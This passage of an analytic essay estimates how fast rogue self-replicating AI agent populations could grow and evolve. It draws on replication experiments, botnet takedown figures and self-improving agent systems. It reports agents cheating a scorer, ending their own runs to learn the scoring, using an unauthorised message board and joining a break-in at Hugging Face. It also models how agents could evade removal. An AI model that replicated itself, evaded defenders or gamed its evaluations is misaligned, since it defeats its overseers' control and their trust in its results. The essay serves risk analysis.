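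These improvements were narrow, since the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt others. An agent that copies itself needs many skills in sequence, so a variant that gained one skill but lost two might leave fewer copies. Some of the gains also came from better formatting. On school mathematics problems, Gan and Isola had the best 50 of 3,000 variants of a 3-billion-weight model vote on each answer. Of the gain over the original model, 19.0 percentage points came from putting answers in the required format and 12.3 from solving more problems. Formatting could matter to an agent too, because a command with a misplaced bracket fails.

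But ordinary copying doesn't add random numbers to every weight. An agent would have to do that on purpose, and if it then tested the results and kept the best, it would be redesigning itself.

### What thirty random variants can do

Evolution strategies are a family of training methods that use random changes in this way. The program makes variants of a model by adding random noise to its weights, and scores each one. It then averages the noise, counting the noise from higher-scoring variants more, and adds a little of that average to the original model's weights. The next round starts from the updated model.

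Older versions of evolution strategies used 10,000 or more variants per round for models with at most a few million weights. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used 30 variants per round to fine-tune models with up to 8 billion weights. The task was Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. They compared the results with those of PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement learning methods, and gave every method the same number of training evaluations.

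| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion weights | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Across all seven models Qiu and colleagues tested, the evolution strategy raised accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO.

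*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a single pair of variants can be enough, so thirty is not a fixed minimum. Runs with so few variants often fail because the program rescales the scores, which erases the size of the difference between them. But *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that pretraining, which builds a model's abilities from scratch, needs large populations. Small populations seem to work when the model is already close to what the task requires.

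In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-weight model on Countdown and small Sudoku puzzles for 500 rounds, with 30 variants in each round. For most of the training, every variant scored worse than its parent, yet the parent kept improving.

A large random step reduces the model's ability in any direction, but by different amounts, and the differences show which directions are better. The program moves the model towards the variants that lost least and away from those that lost most, with a step about a tenth as long as the ones it tested. In a single variant, the useless part of the movement is about 84,000 times as large as the useful part, and averaging 30 variants reduces the ratio to about 15,000. The model still improves because it tolerates small movements in irrelevant directions. When Dailey and colleagues followed only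 the best of the 30 variants, shortening its step to the usual length, the model improved much less.

This result doesn't carry over to natural selection, because evolution strategies rely on a central process. In Qiu and colleagues' program, one main process collects all the scores, computes the average and updates every copy of the model. Under blind selection, thirty variants worse than their parent would leave fewer copies than the parent and die out, and nothing would combine their failures into a better direction. Even a variant that did better would pass on its whole random change, including the useless part.

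The scores would also be much noisier. Qiu and colleagues tested each variant on a set of problems, with no randomness in its answers. For rogue agents, the score is the number of copies an agent leaves, which depends heavily on luck. If that number follows a Poisson distribution, telling a variant with fitness 1.1 from one with fitness 1.0 takes about 800 agents of each kind. A rogue population could run an evolution strategy if one agent gathered scores from the others and sent back new weights, but that would be deliberate redesign.

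### Merging two models

Model merging is the closest thing that weights have to recombination. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) gives a simple recipe for two parents that come from the same base model:

child = base + a × (parent 1 − base) + (1 − a) × (parent 2 − base)

The computer applies this to every weight, with a random mixing proportion a. Merging needs no further training, and *Mergenetic* (Minut, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) describes software that does it on consumer graphics cards. But merging two identical models gives the same model, so merging can rearrange differences between copies but can't create the first ones.

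Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, tested how far the comparison with biology holds. Merging three specialists, each trained on a different kind of puzzle, gave a model that scored 0.87 overall, against 0.81 for the best specialist. Sex gives a population the same advantage by combining useful mutations that arose in different individuals. On harder tasks, averaging diluted each specialist's skill, and the merged model only matched the best specialist, at 0.41. Sending each question to the right specialist, without merging them, scored 0.50.

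Repeated merging can do much worse. Gilestro followed three lines of models for six generations, training each on a new skill every generation. When every model had to merge with one from another line each generation, average accuracy fell to 0.27, compared with 0.80 for models that never merged. When models could skip merges that didn't help, the average was 0.79. Conflicting conventions were part of the problem: if one parent has learned to answer "yes" or "no" and the other "1" or "2", their child can't satisfy both. But introducing this conflict earlier or later didn't change when accuracy collapsed, so the timing must depend on something else that grows over the generations.

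Merged weights are heritable, but models don't merge by accident, because somebody has to run a merging program. If agents merged without testing the result, the recombination would be blind, and Gilestro's experiment suggests that it could ruin a population. If they tested each merged model and kept only the good ones, they would be doing deliberate redesign.

### Different starting models

A population that starts with several models already has large inherited differences. For example, small models struggled to replicate in Anthropic's experiments, while GLM-5.2 and stronger models succeeded in simplified tests, according to The Straits Times. Copying with checksums preserves these differences exactly. There are also many models to start from, since Hugging Face hosted more than three million by 2026, according to Gilestro, most of them derived from a few originals.

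The companies that built these models designed them carefully, but not for spreading on hijacked machines, so the differences in how well they spread are mostly accidental. Selection could act on these differences quickly. If one model leaves 50% more copies per generation than the rest, it goes from 1% of the population to 99% in about 23 generations. The most capable model won't necessarily win, because a smaller one may fit on far more devices.

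This source of differences runs out once every agent uses the same model, and further progress then requires a new one. An agent could download one, but choosing it for its test results would be a deliberate change.

### Agents that consist of a few text files

Prompts and notes vary far more readily than weights. The inherited part of an agent can be small. In OpenClaw, a free program for running agents that became popular in early 2026, the text files that distinguish one agent from another total about 50 kilobytes. The rest of the program is public, and the agent can use a company's model over the internet instead of carrying its own. To replicate, it needs to copy its files to another server and start the program there. An agent that spreads this way is called a personality self-replicator.

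The agent's files are about 360,000 times smaller than the weights of a 9-billion-weight model, and take about a second to send. They also tolerate changes well, because a language model usually understands a misspelled instruction, whereas a misspelled word can stop an ordinary program. A single sentence can alter what an agent does all day. If such agents began to spread, those whose files made them better at copying themselves, or more inclined to, would become more common. But no edit to the files can give the underlying model abilities far beyond its own, and the company that runs the model could cut the agents off.

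But a language model usually writes the edits. If an agent fails to rent a server and adds a note on how to do it next time, it has made a useful change on purpose, and its copies inherit the note. Boudry and Friederich argue that evolution becomes less Darwinian as intelligent agents direct more of the changes, and as more improvements pass between lineages instead of from parent to offspring. Text files make both easy, since any agent can read another's notes and adopt them.

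Yudkowsky made a similar point about companies. People supply complex new designs that would take thousands of bits to describe, and bankruptcy adds a few bits by removing the companies that fail. A model that rewrites a page of an agent's instructions also supplies thousands of bits at once, while the survival or loss of that copy adds perhaps one or two.

Some of the variation would still be blind, even though a model wrote it. An agent might shorten its notes and drop a line telling it to ask its owner before opening new accounts. If it made the edit only to save space, any effect on its fitness would be accidental. Such side effects are probably the largest source of blind variation in a rogue population, because they are frequent, heritable and rarely fatal.

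If each new agent's files contained one such edit, and one edit in a thousand gave a 10% advantage, the rate of favourable mutations would be 100 times what the last section assumed. By Desai and Fisher's formula, a population of 10 million agents would then gain about 0.011 in fitness per generation, five times the figure in the table.

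## How large, fast-breeding and strongly selected could a rogue population be?

At a gain of 0.011 per generation, a population's relative fitness doubles in about 63 generations. That takes less than three days if a generation lasts an hour, and more than five years if it lasts a month. Calculating how long blind selection would take therefore requires the generation time as well as the number of agents, N, and the selection coefficient, s. Estimates of all three must rely on laboratory tests, the history of ordinary malware and a good deal of guessing.

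### How long does a copy take to make?

In 2026 three research groups published experiments in which AI agents copied models from machine to machine. The copying took from under an hour to several days.

The shortest copying times come from Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, in which an agent had to install a language model and its scaffold on another machine in a test network and start them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts. A year earlier the figure was about 6%, according to the website Live in the Future. Palisade also simulated a chain of such copies, using the measured times and success rates and assuming an unlimited supply of targets. The simulation produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. That is 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes.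 If every copy keeps trying and 81% of attempts succeed, each round of attempts multiplies the population by 1.81, and 16 rounds of 45 minutes give about 13,000 copies.

But the researchers had Opus install a Qwen model instead of itself, because Opus runs on its maker's servers and has no access to its own weights, while anyone can download Qwen's. In a real chain the Qwen copies would have to make the later copies, and they succeeded less often than Opus. The version with 27 billion weights succeeded in 33% of attempts and the one with 122 billion in 6% to 19%. If a Qwen attempt also takes 45 minutes and a third of attempts succeed, the population doubles every 109 minutes and has about 96 members after twelve hours, instead of 13,000.

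Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured growth over a longer period in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They built a worm, a program that copies itself between computers without human help, and had a language model direct it. They ran it fifteen times, for seven days each, in an isolated network of 33 machines. On average it copied itself to 20.4 of them and reached 5.1 generations, or about 33 hours per generation. Growth from one machine to 21 is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours. The worm was using up its targets, so it might have grown faster in a larger network. Not every copy was a complete agent, because only machines with a graphics processor ran the model. Copies on weaker machines sent their queries to the ones that did.

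The slowest growth estimates are for cheap household devices. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, the Anthropic study that used television boxes, Zhou and Freeman (2026) expect a doubling time of days. Gemma4-26B-A4B, the 26-billion-weight model they tested, produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second on its fifteen boxes, or about 34,000 a day. At the speeds they measured, this model would need 71 to 150 hours to set up a server on a new device, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers*. A smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, would need 28 to 51 hours.

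These times cover one set-up, but a copy of the larger model needs fifteen boxes. An agent that worked out the set-up afresh for each box would spend at least 44 days on one copy. If the boxes were identical, it could instead save the commands that worked on the first and repeat them on the other fourteen with little further thought. A doubling time of days seems to require this kind of reuse.

Older worms spread far faster. In 2003, Slammer infected most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within about ten minutes, as *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) recounts. It was a tiny fixed program that did no reasoning. An AI agent could also use fixed programs for routine steps, but it would still have to copy its weights to each new machine. Over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second, a 9-billion-weight model compressed to 4.5 gigabytes takes half an hour to copy,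 and a 100-gigabyte model takes 11 hours.

### What the test conditions leave out

Security experts have criticized all of this work as too easy for the agents. Palisade used a chain of deliberately vulnerable systems, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, told The Guardian that such test environments are "like soft jelly", in remarks that Futurism reprinted. He expects that an agent would be caught if it sent 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy. According to Live in the Future, a rogue agent would also have to find vulnerable machines, work out which had enough computing power and avoid detection systems that Palisade did not install. Palisade calls the simulator's result an upper bound. Guan and colleagues also deliberately planted weaknesses in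 their network, though they chose ones common in real companies.

Most of these objections imply a lower success rate or a longer search, which would slow growth greatly but not stop it by itself. If only 5% of 45-minute attempts succeed, the population doubles every 11 hours. If 1% succeed, it doubles every 52 hours, about sixty times slower than at an 81% success rate. Whether the population grows at all then depends on how quickly defenders remove agents.

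In Anthropic's study, Zhou and Freeman tested the whole copying sequence on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other model with downloadable weights completed the sequence by itself. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge that the result is an upper bound because the devices required no login. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, far too many for the devices, so it ran on a separate server and installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each device. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the tests showed no self-replication at all, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026).

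Kurtzer is right on this point. The installed models could not make the next copy, so their evolutionary fitness was zero. The success rate of four in five measures how well a large model can install small ones, and it can't be used to calculate population growth. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, quotes Zhou and Freeman conceding, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

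The objection doesn't apply to the other two studies in the same way. Palisade's Qwen agents copied their own weights, and the Toronto worm ran its model on the machines it had captured. Both needed data-centre graphics processors or something similar. So the laboratory evidence for complete replication comes from powerful machines, while researchers have measured only separate steps on household devices.

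### How many copies could the hardware hold?

In November 2024 METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do, saw no decisive barrier to rogue agents reaching "thousands or millions of human-equivalents", according to the Longterm Wiki. METR thought that agents could pay for their own hardware. If they captured 5% of one common kind of email fraud, they would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, $200 million would rent about 11,000 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips for a year.

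METR's staff disagreed about whether the least capable agents that could replicate would ever reach a dangerous scale, which they put at more than 10,000 H100s. Their analysis also considered the agents' total work in human-equivalents, which is different from the number of copies. That number depends on how much memory each copy uses.

The Kimwolf botnet gives a ceiling for the number of copies that home devices could hold. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that it infected more than 1.8 million Android devices, and other counts put its peak above two million. One copy of Zhou and Freeman's 26-billion-weight model took up fifteen television boxes, each holding two of the model's layers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). At that rate, two million devices would hold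 about 133,000 copies. If each box held the same number of weights, a 9-billion-weight model would need six boxes, and the botnet would hold about 333,000 copies.

Real numbers would be lower. The boxes in the experiment had 4 gigabytes of memory, which Tom's Hardware calls a relative luxury among such devices, and they were all on one local network. Few homes have fifteen television boxes, so most groups would have to span several homes, and the model would run even more slowly over the internet.

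A model that fitted on a single device would raise the maximum to two million copies, but models of that size are unreliable. Saxton ran one with 1 billion weights on a small home-automation computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It followed his rules for a while, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. He tested only one model for one evening, but copying an agent to an unfamiliar machine is much harder than switching on a light.

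Zhou and Freeman estimate that the 133,000 agents in a full botnet would together produce only about as much text as 40 H100s. This low output doesn't matter for blind selection, because a slow agent and a fast one each count as one copy.

A population running in data centres on 10,000 H100s, METR's threshold, would have 250 times the computing power of the botnet but probably fewer copies. Each chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, enough for one compressed copy of a 27-billion-weight model, so 10,000 chips could hold about 10,000 copies. GLM-5.2 takes up more than a terabyte, so each copy needs at least 13 chips and the same hardware could hold fewer than 770. Several agents, each with its own notes and prompt, can share one set of weights. This would raise the number of agents, but those sharing weights could differ only in their text files.

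Hardware capacity matters only if agents can get into the machines. According to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, the main bottleneck for large worms is the need for powerful attacks on widely used software that work without any action by a user. Without such an attack, a population might stop at a few thousand badly protected machines, however much hardware exists worldwide.

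The "Rogue Replication Timeline" of *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, gives larger numbers. Its rogue agents grow to about 100,000 by November 2026, and a better model then replaces most of them and reaches a million. November 2026 has passed without any public report of such a population. The scenario's figures happen to be close to the hardware estimates, but they are not evidence for those estimates.

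### Seventeen doublings, then replacement

Growth from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings, because 2^17 is about 131,000. The exact ceiling hardly changes the number of doublings. If each copy needed only ten devices, Kimwolf's 1.8 million devices would hold 180,000 copies, which would take 17.5 doublings to reach.

A growing population divides the work of infecting devices among more and more agents, so the total work doesn't show how long the spread would take. Tom's Hardware objects that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 agent-years, even at 28 hours per device, but a population that doubled every six days would fill them in about 100 days. At the rate in Palisade's simulator, it would take 15 hours.

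Deaths slow the population's growth. According to the Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026), the population grows only if infected devices infect enough others. When internet providers quarantined customers infected by the Mirai botnet, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. If the risk of removal is the same every day and the average infection lasts L days, the share left after 14 days is e^(−14/L). The average infection therefore lasts 10.4 days without notification and 5.5 days with quarantine.

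Suppose a rogue population would double every three days if no agent were ever removed. With losses like Mirai's, it would double every 5.1 days if nobody notified the owners, and would fill the botnet in about three months. Under quarantine, it would double every 13.7 days and take about eight months. The population could grow faster than this, because restarting a device removed Mirai but would not remove an agent stored on disk.

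These estimates may also be too optimistic about the agents. A model spread over fifteen boxes stops working when any box drops out. If each box lasts 10.4 days on average, the first of fifteen drops out after about 17 hours, while setting up a new copy takes at least 71 hours. Such agents would die out unless they kept spare boxes or replaced lost ones quickly. A model on six boxes would lose its first after about 42 hours, and setting up a copy takes 28 to 51 hours, so losses and new copies would roughly balance. In an earlier round of tests by AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, more capable models did well at obtaining computing power but struggled to copy themselves onto it and to maintain access.

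Selection has little time to act while the population is growing. If each doubling counts as one generation, a variant with a 10% advantage grows only about fivefold relative to the rest over 17 doublings. Any evolution would mostly happen after the population has filled the available hardware.

Once the population has filled the available machines, a new copy can start only where an old one has disappeared. An agent that can copy itself in 45 minutes may still wait a week for a free machine. If the risk of removal and the rate of copying are constant, the average age at which agents copy themselves equals their average lifetime. The death rate therefore determines the generation time, and faster copying doesn't shorten it.

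Defenders who clean machines faster can therefore speed up the population's evolution. Going from no notification to quarantine would cut the generation time from 10.4 to 5.5 days and raise the number of generations per year from 35 to 66. If other agents refill the cleaned machines at once, the population stays as large as before and evolves almost twice as fast. Cleaning slows improvement only if it also shrinks the population greatly, because the speed of evolution in a large population depends only weakly on N.

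### How strongly would defenders select?

In a full population, the number of copies an agent leaves is roughly its lifetime multiplied by how often it wins a free machine. A variant that lasts 10% longer than the others, or wins free machines 10% more often, has s = 0.1.

The Mirai figures give a range for how strongly takedowns could select for variants that avoid them. If every provider quarantined infected customers, a variant that always avoided quarantine would last 10.4 days instead of 5.5, so s would be about 0.9. If only a tenth of infected devices were with such providers, s would be about 0.05. Both figures are upper limits, because a variant that avoided quarantine only some of the time would gain less.

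Security patches probably select less strongly among AI agents than among ordinary worms. An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of attacks, so a patch stops the variants that depend on the patched flaw and spares those that use another. Guan and colleagues' worm made a new plan for each machine, so patching one flaw closed only one route. If all agents run the same model, they are about equally able to look for another way in, so a patch reduces the number of machines they can reach but does little to favour one variant over another. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists patching, isolating machines, dividing up networks and cancelling stolen credentials as measures that still stop such a worm from spreading.

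Competition for hardware could produce the largest differences, at least at first. At the midpoints of Anthropic's estimates, the 9-billion-weight model sets up a server 2.8 times as fast as the 26-billion one. If speed alone decided which model got a free machine, s would be 1.8. But the smaller model would also have to complete the whole copying sequence, which neither model can yet do reliably. Once one model has taken over, only differences in settings and notes remain. A steady s of 0.1 is a guess for those, and probably a generous one, because most accidental changes to a settings file make far less difference than that.

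A cull can make a rare variant common much faster than a steady advantage can. Suppose defenders learn to recognise nearly all the agents and remove 99.9% of a population of 133,000 in one day, but the method misses a variant that makes up one in 10,000 agents. The 13 agents of this variant survive, along with about 133 ordinary ones that escape by luck. The variant has gone from 0.01% of the population to 9%. With a steady advantage of 10%, the same rise would take about 72 generations.

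The same cull works only once, because after a second round nearly all the survivors are immune to it, so its enormous s should not be applied to every generation. It also favours one trait, escaping that method, and whatever else the 13 survivors carry spreads with it. If they lack an improvement that most of the population had acquired, the improvement is largely lost. The variant that escapes must also exist before the cull. If only one agent in a million had it, the chance that a population of 133,000 would contain at least one would be 12%.

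Culls also make a population evolve as though it were smaller. Population geneticists estimate the effects of chance on a population of changing size from the harmonic mean of its sizes, which gives most weight to the smallest. A population of 133,000 that falls to 1,330 in one generation out of ten is as subject to chance as a steady population of about 12,000, so it loses more of its slight improvements to random drift.

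### Three scenarios

Zhou and Freeman, quoted by Cybernews, expect that autonomous replication could take several forms: a slow "digital slime mold" on poorly secured devices, a model that rapidly breaks into data centres, or one that tricks people into paying for its computing. The first two correspond to the home-device and data-centre estimates above. The third suits text-only agents such as personality self-replicators, because an agent that pays for its computing doesn't need to carry any weights.

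For home devices, a generation time of seven days lies between the two Mirai figures. This assumes that an agent can replace lost devices well enough to last about as long as a single infection did.

Data centres have staff and software that watch for intruders, so agents there would probably be removed sooner, and their one-day lifetime is a guess. The higher s is also a guess, made because closer monitoring should make inherited differences in behaviour matter more. The population size is 10,000 because 10,000 chips, METR's threshold, could hold that many copies.

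For text-only agents, copying time depends on how long they take to find and pay for a server, perhaps an hour. A reader commenting on the essay *Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that such agents would almost immediately fill any niche that could support them, because copying is so cheap. Money would then limit their number. If each agent costs $10 a day, an income of $200 million a year would support about 55,000.

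These agents are the most exposed to culls, since a company could block thousands of accounts in an afternoon. But another reader of *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that the agents could switch models almost as easily as they change a prompt, so a block by one company might remove only those that failed to switch in time. Three days is a guess at the average time before an agent loses its account or runs out of money.

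The values of s in the table are for steady advantages and leave out culls. N is the population size at which hardware or money runs out.

| Scenario | Time to make a copy | Generation time once full | Generations per year | N | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, on home devices | 3 to 6 days (calculated from Anthropic's tests) | 7 days (guess based on Mirai) | 52 | 130,000 (hardware ceiling) | 0.1 (guess) |
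| Fast, in data centres | 1 hour (Palisade's simulator, best case) | 1 day (guess) | 365 | 10,000 (guess based on METR's threshold) | 0.2 (guess) |
| Text-only, using rented models | 1 hour (guess) | 3 days (guess) | 120 | 55,000 (guess based on income) | 0.1 (guess) |

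## How fast do agents improve when they change themselves on purpose?

In the three scenarios, the agents in a full population turn over every one to seven days. An agent that changes itself on purpose doesn't have to wait for the next generation. How fast it improves depends on its redesign cycle, the time it needs to propose, build, test and adopt a change. Writing a note takes seconds, and the agent can see whether it helped on the next attempt at the job. Rewriting the scaffold takes hours, because the agent has to try the new version on dozens of tasks. Building a better model takes a company months.

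Every cycle also needs an evaluator. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers by what a system improves and who or what checks the improvement. In nearly all of them, software scores each change and people audit the outcome. Systems improved most where the check was most reliable, as with a proof checker, and least where a model judged its own work. Without outside feedback, language models mostly fail to correct their own reasoning and can make their answers worse.

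### Notes that a parent leaves for its copies

Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that in Anthropic's October 2026 tests of inherited notes, the rate of successful set-ups by copies of Qwen3.5-9B nearly doubled, from 45% at first to 84% by the fifth generation. If the 45% was the first generation's rate and that generation had no notes, the rise took four hand-overs, and each one multiplied the success rate by about 1.17 on average.

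Anthropic supplied the test, which checked only whether a set-up worked. One cycle takes as long as one set-up, perhaps 45 minutes on data-centre hardware and 28 to 51 hours on television boxes. The notes add little work, since the agent has to attempt the set-up anyway.

This is inherited learning rather than selection, because the copies improved without any line having to die out. They all ran the same model, and later copies did better because of what they had read. The gain belongs to the transmission term of the Price equation and would appear even in a single line of descent with one copy per generation, where the selection term is zero because there are no rivals.

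Selection could raise the success rate by the same amount only if some agent already had the better notes. Suppose one agent in a population of 133,000 succeeds 84% of the time, the rest succeed 45% of the time, and no agent adds to the notes. The more successful agent leaves 1.87 times as many copies as each of the others, and its descendants need about 19 generations to make up half of the population.

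The notes can't keep producing gains of this size, because going from 84% to perfect success would be a relative improvement of only 19%. Notes about one kind of device may also be of little use on another. And the model itself is unchanged, so a copy that loses the notes would perform only as well as the first generation did at the start.

### Improvements that spread by message

Agents can also pass an improvement to agents that are already running, as OpenAI's agents did during the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had done.

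About 1,200 agents, each in a separate test environment, used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a summary that more than 50 agents had posted within a few hours of the first message. The agents developed a way of cheating that worked across the whole test in less than four hours. Later, one agent made a discovery about Hugging Face's systems, and hundreds of others were using it within hours.

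A variant with a 10% advantage would need about 74 generations to spread from one agent to half of a population of 1,200. The agents on the message board could adopt an improvement as soon as they had read about it, without waiting for it to spread over generations.

Messages also preserve knowledge that blind selection would lose when an agent stops before copying itself. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scoring worked. One agent passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. The second agent then directed much of the research into cheating.

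The investigation shows how fast improvements can spread, but not how much they help, because it doesn't report a success rate that rises over time. OpenAI had supplied the tasks and the scorer, and the agents put much of their effort into fooling that scorer. Conditions for sharing were also unusually good. The agents had a common place to write, and most of those involved in the attack ran the same model, so what worked for one was likely to work for another.

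### How the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its scaffold

Notes and messages leave an agent's program as it was. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that rewrites its own program whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help, and named it after the logician Kurt Gödel. Such proofs are impractical for real software. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and can view or replace whole files. The system then repeats four steps:

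1. **Choose a parent.** The program picks an agent from an archive at random, favouring those with high scores and few children. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.
2. **Propose an edit.** The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, decides which feature to add next, and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent, the child.
3. **Test the child.** It attempts 10 programming tasks. If it shows that it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest children go on to a larger set.
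4. **Archive it.** The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The main test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. An agent solves a task if its fix passes the project's own tests. After 80 cycles, the share of tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the share rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

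The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced a new agent every 4.2 hours, with two in progress at a time. Weng, Antoniades and colleagues (2026) later ran a version of the system with newer models. Their paper, *Group-Evolving Agents*, puts the cost of producing 60 agents at about $13,000, mostly for testing them.

The edits were ones a programmer might make. One let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of the whole file. Another had it attempt each task several times, with a model choosing the best attempt. The edits still helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to a different model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of the tasks in the original scaffold and 59.5% in the evolved one.

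The archive was important because it kept agents that scored lower than their parents. Two of these were ancestors of the best agent, and a rule that kept only the top scorer would have discarded them. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive and always edited the latest working version, one bad edit made later improvements harder. People wrote the rules for choosing parents and keeping children, and the agents could not change those rules.

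### Later systems share what the branches learn

Each branch of the archive's family tree is isolated, so improvements in different branches compete instead of combining, as in clonal interference in population genetics. In Weng and colleagues' run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, four useful tools appeared in side branches and never reached the best agent.

Weng and colleagues' own system, Group-Evolving Agents, picks two parents at a time and lets each read the other's past edits, failed attempts and logs before writing its child. It produced 60 agents in 30 rounds for $13,000, or $217 per agent, which is about the same total cost as the older system. Its best agent drew on 17 ancestors, compared with 9 for the older system's best. Sharing also helped agents repair bugs. When the researchers planted a bug in one agent's code, a group with a healthy member fixed it in 1.4 rounds on average,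 while an isolated agent took 5.

The score of Weng and colleagues' system on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20% to 71%, while the Darwin Gödel Machine reached 56.7%. The 51-point rise doesn't measure scaffold edits alone, because they replaced the model with a stronger one two-thirds of the way through each run. The 14-point difference between the two systems is better evidence that sharing helps, because both switched models at the same stage.

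Yan, Hou and colleagues avoided this problem in *The View from Nowhere* (October 2026) by using the same models throughout. Their method, population-centred evolution, uses the whole population as evidence. Before a parent agent writes its edit, a program tallies every earlier variant's results on one chosen task. A model then compares the successes with the failures and suggests which part of the code might explain the difference.

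In one case, 17 variants had attempted the same bug report. Six solved it, ten submitted no fix, and one changed only the tests. Earlier edits had allowed more retries, but these did not consistently succeed. The parent compared the attempts and found the real fault, which was that the agent could finish without checking whether it had produced a fix. The child's scaffold made that check and tried to repair an empty result.

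Over ten generations of two children each, the score on 200 SWE-bench tasks rose from 52.0% to 72.1%. On Polyglot, the score rose from 65.1% to 96.7%. The SWE-bench run used 1.92 billion tokens, or 96 million per child, 36% less than Group-Evolving Agents used with the same models.

Other designs change when the edits happen or which agents make them. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine evaluates a parent partly by how well its descendants perform, which is closer to biological fitness than the parent's own score is.

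### Selection among variants that a model wrote

All of these population systems have parents, offspring, inheritance and selection, and several have names taken from biology. Their variation is deliberate rather than blind, though, because a model reads about failures and writes each variant to fix them.

Yan and colleagues tested how much this reading matters. They ran several versions of their system on Polyglot with the same models and schedule, varying only the evidence the model received before each edit. After two generations, the best scores were 95% to 98% in the versions that compared results across the population, and 80% to 85% in those that did not. A separate summary of every variant's record did not help the lower-scoring versions catch up. Selection worked the same way in every version, so the difference came from better-informed edits.

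Informed edits also succeed more often than accidental ones would. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that accepted 7 of 99 proposed rewrites in one run, and two and four in two further runs. That is roughly 2% to 7% of proposals, whereas the earlier estimate for accidental edits to an agent's notes assumed that one in a thousand would help. Some acceptances may be due to lucky scores, but luck would have to explain nearly all of them to bring the rate down to one in a thousand.

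The edits are also large. Weng and colleagues report that eight rounds of changes on SWE-bench added 9,663 lines of code. At Worden's limit of one bit per generation, selection would need about five million generations to determine that much text. Code is repetitive, so its true information content is smaller, perhaps much smaller. Most of that information comes from the model's training on human-written code, so the agent doesn't have to discover by trial and error how a file editor works.

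### Does a better agent improve itself faster?

If each improvement makes the next one easier to find, the gain per cycle should grow. The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence for this. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent write every edit, instead of letting improved agents write their own, the early gains soon tapered off.

AIDE² is a more direct test. An outer agent rewrites the code of a research agent, whose job is to make other programs score higher, for example by training a better model or finding a faster algorithm. The new version then works on a set of tasks with a fixed budget, and the outer agent keeps the rewrite if the results score better on hidden data. Weco's researchers chose the tasks and the hidden tests.

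In eight days, the average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. The best version from the eight-day run matched or beat that agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which the tasks used for selection didn't cover. It also cheated less often on a separate set of tasks, although nobody had selected for that.

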